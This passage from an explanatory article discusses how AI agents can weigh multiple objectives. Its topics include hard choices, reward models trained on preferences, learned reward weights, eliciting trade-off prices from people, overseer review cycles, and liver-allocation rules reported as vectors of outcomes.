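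Wang has not tested the idea. Someone would also still have to choose where the range begins and ends, though a price of 29 dollars may be hardly less reasonable than one of 30. When an agent reports a hard choice, a company buying a power plant can hold a meeting, but a self-driving car can't hand every such choice to its passenger in traffic. Wang accepts that it may be better for the agent simply to choose in such cases.

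Hard choices also affect agents that learn from people's preferences. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked at random, or may have found the choice hard and then made up their mind. The record is the same in each case. When people choose each of two answers half the time, the reward models described in the section on language models give both the same score. A slightly better version of one answer would then score higher than the other answer, even if people comparing the two would still have no preference.

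### Who supplies the utility function

Recent work on the single-number side still starts from many measurements. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to draw on signals such as costs, exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. They propose a neural network that combines these signals into one reward according to the user's wishes. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reports being.

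This moves the choice of weights from the engineer to the user, who does not have to state them. But the weights are now implicit in a network, where they are harder to find than the factor of ten in the power-station study. The network also learns from the satisfaction of the user, who is not always the person affected. For example, an air-taxi passenger may rate a flight highly while people on the ground have to listen to its noise.

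Another approach is to ask people, either with the gamble between plants B and C or with a series of simple choices. A buyer who picks plant A over plant B, counting only cost and emissions, reveals an emissions price below 50 dollars a tonne. If the same buyer picks the cleaner plant from a pair that would tie at a price of 30 dollars a tonne, the buyer's price must be between 30 and 50. That range may be enough to settle the choice. If the answers contradict each other, the buyer may have made a mistake, have a preference that no weighted sum expresses, or have no settled preference.

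Contradictions are likely, because psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often violate the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Bowling and colleagues reply that their result concerns goals that someone can express rationally, not how people behave. This defends the theorem but does not help an engineer, who has only people's statements and choices to work from.

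Vamplew and colleagues expect people to get the objectives and weights wrong at first, so they propose a cycle of review. The agent learns a range of policies, an overseer picks one, and after an incident or a regular inspection the overseer can pick a different policy or add an objective. They also want the agent to recognise unfamiliar trade-offs. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, an agent that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production should ask a person or shut down safely, if there is time.

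The allocation of donated livers, which Wang describes, uses both a single number and a vector. When a liver becomes available, a rule has to rank the patients immediately by a single score, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The size of that penalty affects who lives. Researchers simulated hundreds of such rules on past records and reported a vector for each, consisting of total deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances. They left the choice of rule to policymakers, who could see how many more or fewer deaths a more equal distribution between regions would cause before they settled on a penalty.
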